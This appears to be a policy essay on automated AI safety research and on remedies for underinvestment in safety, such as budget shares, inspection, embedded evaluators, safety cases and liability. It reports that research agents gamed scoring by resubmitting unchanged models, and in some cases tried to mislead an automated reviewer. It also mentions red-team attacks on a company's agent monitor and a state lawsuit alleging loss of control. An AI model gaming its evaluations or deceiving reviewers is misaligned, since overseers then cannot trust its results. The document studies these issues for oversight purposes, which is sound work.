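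In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents do on safety problems that already have benchmarks. They chose ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, and paired each with a small, freely available model. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

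The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising an honesty score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each one. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the shares. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gaps, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40. A method scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved, so learning the quirks of a single test is not enough. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

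On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In a comparison that Anthropic highlights, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 per cent. But in two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent.

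In the full human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Luck probably inflated its score, as it does when a company picks the best of many leaderboard results. A separate comparison avoids some of this problem. The agents did about as well in 30 new runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

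Chen and colleagues confirmed attempted cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, and they reported none of the 39 as a success. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on suspected cheating, so it may have overlooked the same problems as the agents.

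Such gains may not carry over to production models. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on using a weak model to train a stronger one, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had scored in 2023. A server returned a score for each idea, and nine agents far outperformed human researchers. But The Decoder reports that when Anthropic applied the winning method to its own production model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

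Chen and colleagues came closer to a production model by having the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of this, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, while the released model's training had to cover much more than these ten problems.

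Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that researchers can already measure, because agents need a score to optimize. They also expect some harder failures to appear only when models work for days at a time. Testing each fix would then take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Capability researchers face a similar delay, though. Once a model can do most tasks that take a person a week, researchers need even longer tasks to tell whether the next model is better.

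### Two questions without scores

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research that no program could score. The research questions were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives unfamiliar kinds of data. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. People who had written the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a conference.

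The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests and did not go back to look for better ones. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A reviewing program available to the agents never accepted a draft, and they responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, but it ran out of money in just over two days.

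Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They released the reviews and survey responses so that others could check their judgement.

The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is suggestive because both studies used the same model. But the standards also differed, since writing a paper good enough for NeurIPS is harder than improving a small model's benchmark scores. Neither of the two open-ended questions was mainly about making AI systems more capable. The study therefore provides evidence that agents struggle with open-ended research, but it cannot show that they struggle as much when that research is on capabilities.

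The reviewing program might eventually make some of this research checkable. If it can distinguish good papers from bad ones, a company could train agents on its verdicts. But both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Anthropic's automation index

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

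According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, these figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company built from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings and may overrate Claude's work.

Anthropic does not appear to have divided the 26 per cent between safety and capability. The closest breakdown is its July estimate of research computing, in which safety accounted for about 6 per cent of the total but about 12 per cent of the part that AI systems directed. This means that AI systems directed about twice as large a share of safety computing as of other research computing, whatever share they directed overall. If they directed a fifth of the total, for example, they directed 40 per cent of the computing for safety and 19 per cent of the rest.

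That is the opposite of what the argument about automation predicts, but it is weak evidence. People may still start the largest training runs, and because those runs use so much computing power, they would make capability work look less automated than it is. It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12 per cent as going to "safety monitoring", while Raj and Mint refer to safety work in general. If much of it went to automated checks on other agents, the figure is a poor measure of how quickly safety research is advancing.

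### Dividing the work between agents and people

The experiments suggest that agents' success depends more on whether research can be checked than on whether it concerns capability or safety. Agents made real progress on two safety problems, deception and sycophancy, once these had benchmarks. Capability work would still gain more from automation if a larger share of it is checkable, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the shares. Researchers could start by giving the same agents open-ended questions about capability, such as how to design a new kind of model, and having experts grade the answers, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

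Scored safety research may also become very cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that running one agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips. Larger models would be more expensive to fix. But if agents could reduce a well-measured failure for a few thousand dollars and a company still left it alone, a lack of measurement would be a poor explanation, and the commercial explanation would look stronger.

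Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods and then refine what the agents find. This division of labour resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give one worker all the easily measured tasks and another the rest. It could free safety researchers to spend more time on questions that agents handle badly, such as whether a set of tests has missed something important. It could also make the streetlight effect worse, because a manager who can get a visible reduction in sycophancy within a week may find it harder to justify paying someone for a year to study a kind of deception that no benchmark measures.

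## Remedies that do not need a safety score

A company or a government can reserve part of the research budget for safety, so that funding a year-long study of deception doesn't depend on a manager who wants quick, visible results. The safety team then gets its money whether or not it has a safety score to show.

### Fixed shares of the budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024, contains the best-known proposal of this kind. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 was far lower, at about 6 per cent of research computing.

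A company could raise its safety share to a third by relabelling existing work. Suppose it has 100 units of research computing and calls 6 of them safety. It also uses 15 units to train models to follow instructions, 8 to test how well they can hack and 5 to make them more accurate. These three uses are arguably safety work too, and counting them brings the total to 34.

Bengio and colleagues' list of research topics to fund doesn't rule this out. It includes robustness, or reliable behaviour in new situations, and they acknowledge that some aspects of robustness improve as models get larger. OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team shows how a category can widen. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman later reaffirmed the pledge as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety measures, which could cover far more than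 one team's research.

Relabelling is easiest to detect if the company must also apply the new definition to last year's projects. In the example, last year's share would also be 34 per cent, so everyone could see that the share had not changed. Outside reviewers could also classify a random sample of projects without seeing the company's labels. If one in ten "safety" projects is actually capability work, a random sample of 30 of them has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. The reviewers would still have to recognise it, and some projects are both safety and capability work.

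The extra computing power also has to be taken from another use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for safety research, preferably research that outsiders can see, and let them use the rest for capability work. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models whether to take the computing power from customers or from capability research. Customers get less service now if it is taken from them, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point when research chips become free to serve customers.

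In Gan's main scenario, capability research becomes the cheaper source once it uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's computing power. Gan places one leading company above that threshold because at least 73 per cent of its computing bill was not for serving paying customers. The figure matches Anthropic's accounts, but it includes free users and safety work. Without those, the share is at least 62 per cent, which is too close to the threshold to show whether the company exceeds it. The scenario also uses assumed rather than measured risks.

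Gan finds that committing early to a constant share has little downside, even before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless safety work also advances capability. That exception matters because the same overlap between safety and capability work makes relabelling possible.

A company could meet a fixed share with cheap, unambitious projects, because the rule controls only how much it spends. A company that adopted a large share on its own would also risk falling behind its rivals, which is a reason to impose the rule on all of them by law. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a conditional version that gives companies incentives to move resources to safety or new applications only once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. That would cost less while the risk is low, but somebody would have to measure whether a company had crossed the threshold.

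### Separate teams and expert judges

A reserved budget does little for a researcher whose promotion still depends on benchmark results. A company can weaken the link between benchmark scores and careers by putting safety staff in a separate team, reducing the rewards for benchmark gains on other teams, and having experts judge safety work by reading it. The first two steps follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing up tasks. For the third, three specialists from outside the team might read a memo on deception and report whether its methods were sound and whether it changed their minds.

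However, a separate safety team may have little influence over products, because a product team with no safety duties has no reason of its own to read the safety team's memo. Jan Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was separate, complaining that products came first. Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* reports that he left soon after the company unveiled GPT-4o. Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say* cites a Washington Post report in which one employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners".

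The staff who complained about GPT-4o needed the authority to delay its launch, which a better performance review would not have given them. A company could require the safety team's signature before a release. A weaker remedy is to let staff bypass their managers when they raise concerns. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation.

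Weaker rewards for benchmark gains also have a drawback, because a rival that keeps its large bonuses can hire away the engineers who earn them. A company with a comfortable lead might accept this risk, but one in a tight race probably wouldn't.

### How inspection deters

Inspectors can examine a company's conduct instead of scoring its models. They can check whether staff ran the tests the company promised, whether the safety team got the chips it was allotted, and whether a manager overruled a warning. An investor or regulator who cannot tell which of two models is safer can still understand that one developer broke its own rules.

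Inspection deters a company only if the expected penalty for breaking the rules is larger than the savings. Suppose a company saves 10 by skipping its safety measures, and an inspector catches it with probability 0.2. The expected penalty is 0.2 times the fine, so the fine has to be above 10 / 0.2 = 50. If the inspector visits as often but misses half of the violations, the probability falls to 0.1 and the fine has to be above 100.

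Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, build this reasoning into a principal-agent model. The principal promises a company a payment, T, and withholds it if an inspection reveals that the company skipped its safety measures or if harm occurs. The company behaves safely when:

T × [1 − (1 − β)(1 − α)] ≥ κ

Here β is the probability of an inspection, α is the probability that skipping the measures causes harm, and κ is what the company saves by skipping them. If κ is 10, α is 0.01 and nobody inspects, the payment has to be at least 1,000. If β is 0.2, a payment of about 48 is enough. When harm is rare and nobody inspects, a company can gamble on getting away with skipping the measures. If the whole project is worth less than 1,000, no share of its proceeds is large enough to prevent that.

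Fallah and Jordan find that when safety measures cost more, the principal should pay companies more, and may then be able to inspect them less. They also find that a principal with few inspectors may ignore companies that are expensive to inspect, even if those companies are otherwise identical to the rest. A company can therefore benefit from making itself expensive to inspect.

Their inspectors always find out whether the company complied, and their principal can always withhold the money. So far, real inspectors of AI companies have neither advantage.

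### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also endorsed the evaluators' freedom to publish. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

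Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October Anthropic also admitted six METR researchers, on terms that UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access to companies' models.

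On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. The details come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people. Anthropic cannot block publication, but may request narrow redactions |
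| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
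| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, they have limited choice over whom they interview, and no one is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The last gap matters most here because the case for inspection depends on examining the company's conduct, and all four assessors are studying models or tests of models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say in who does the assessing and what they see. But Apollo may publicly explain what it could not check, so readers should at least learn about those limits.

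Short inspections can still find real faults. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was less satisfactory. Three outside researchers spent six days on site, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

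In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its report and leave any penalty to customers, investors or politicians.

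### The Illinois law

Illinois has gone furthest towards making inspection compulsory. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent auditors every year, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. New York required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

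The audits start in 2028, so they are still untested. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect in 2027, and the state's attorney general will enforce the law, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From 2028, large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, as the 13 employees had asked.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Auditors who examine conduct do have to use judgement where a benchmark would give a number. The law reduces this problem by having them check whether a company complied with its own published safety framework. But a company that promises little can comply easily, which makes its audit less useful. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 12 companies had such frameworks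 by the end of 2025. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The endorsement could mean either that OpenAI takes audits seriously or that it expects to pass them easily.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough. Its writers invite others to look for flaws. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and military software already write safety cases. Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, so that companies have to show that a model is safe, rather than regulators having to show that it is dangerous. Government experts would set the acceptable level of risk and examine the argument.

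A safety case would give the researcher with the long memo influence even without a score. If the company cannot release a model without a convincing argument about deception, the product team needs her work. A safety case therefore also fixes the main weakness of a separate safety team.

Apollo's work at OpenAI resembles the examination of a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that the model has not attempted it in internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Suppose a case needs all four claims to hold, and a reader is 90 per cent sure of each. If her doubts are unrelated, she should be about 66 per cent sure of the whole case. She can also tell the company which claim she doubts most, so that it knows where to do more work.

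Anthropic has tried something close to this. In 2025 it argued in writing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 models was very low but not negligible, and METR (2025) reviewed drafts of the argument. METR has reviewed parts of several later reports. But readers cannot check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic relied substantially in that section on private material, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff used its models.

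Criticism can improve safety work even without a score. When OpenAI was testing how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become if somebody retrained them for harm, it asked outside experts to criticise its methods rather than repeat the costly experiments. OpenAI says it changed the procedure as a result and published its reasons for not adopting the remaining recommendations.

A safety case can become a formality if its writers start from the conclusion that the model is safe and collect evidence to match. Preventing this takes a reviewer with enough time, access and expertise to disagree, and the power to stop a release. METR has the expertise, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what they release.

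### Liability

Liability changes the company's costs without changing how safety is measured. In the earlier example of the $10 million safeguard, it would make the company bear all $50 million of the harm instead of $5 million. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, even if they could not have predicted exactly how the model would behave.

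The same calculation applies to lawsuits as to inspections. If victims win only one case in ten, the company expects to pay $5 million of the $50 million in damage and again skips the safeguard. It would adopt the safeguard only if victims won more than one case in five or courts awarded more than the damage done. Victims also can't recover more than the company is worth, so liability is weakest against catastrophes.

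Liability could also discourage the research it is meant to encourage. A memo warning that a model may deceive people could become evidence against the company that paid for it, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing one. Holding companies responsible for what they should have known, as well as what they knew, reduces the incentive to avoid looking for risks or recording them.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. These are one side's allegations at the start of a case, but the lawsuit shows a state can act on a record of incidents without a benchmark.

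### Paying for work without early results

Donors and governments can also pay for research that will have no measurable result for years. Suppose a grantmaker funds ten five-year projects, one of which will succeed, in its fourth year. If she cancels projects that have no results after twelve months, she will cancel all ten. Giving five-year grants to people whose judgement other experts trust avoids this, and it means that funding for researchers outside companies no longer depends on scores. The drawback is that for the first three years she can't tell the good project from the nine failures.

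Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Both let researchers work for years without reporting progress, but they mostly postpone the measurement problem. For example, the judges of a prize for detecting a lying model would still need to be able to tell whether the winning method works.

### Which remedy suits which explanation

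How useful each remedy would be depends on why capability work gets the larger share.

| Remedy | If measurement drives the pattern | If profit and competition drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Strong, because budgets no longer depend on scores | Weak if voluntary, stronger if the law binds every rival and outsiders check the labels |
| Job design | Strong inside a company that values safety | Weak, because the company bears the cost and its rivals do not |
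| Inspection | Useful, because outsiders can judge conduct they could not see before | Strong only if violations lead to a large penalty |
| Safety cases | Strong, because a release depends on unscored work | Strong only if somebody can block the release |
| Liability | Limited, because managers still cannot see which safety work is worth paying for | Strong, except for catastrophes and harm that is hard to trace |
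| Long-term funding | Strong for researchers outside companies | Useful for research, but companies may not adopt the results |

Most of the remedies that a company can adopt alone would do little to counter competitive pressure. A chief executive who values safety can quickly set up a separate team or reserve a fifth of the company's chips for safety work, but she may regret it soon after if a rival releases a new model. Remedies that would withstand competitive pressure need a legislature, a court or a regulator.

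Bengio and colleagues' full proposal would help under either explanation, because it combines compulsory safety cases with liability for claims that turn out to be false. Product teams would need the memo on deception, and the company would pay if the memo were wrong for reasons it should have noticed. The proposal depends on officials who can tell a good argument from a bad one, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can build that expertise quickly. Until they do, most people able to judge a safety case will work for the companies that write them or for the few small organisations to which those companies choose to give access.
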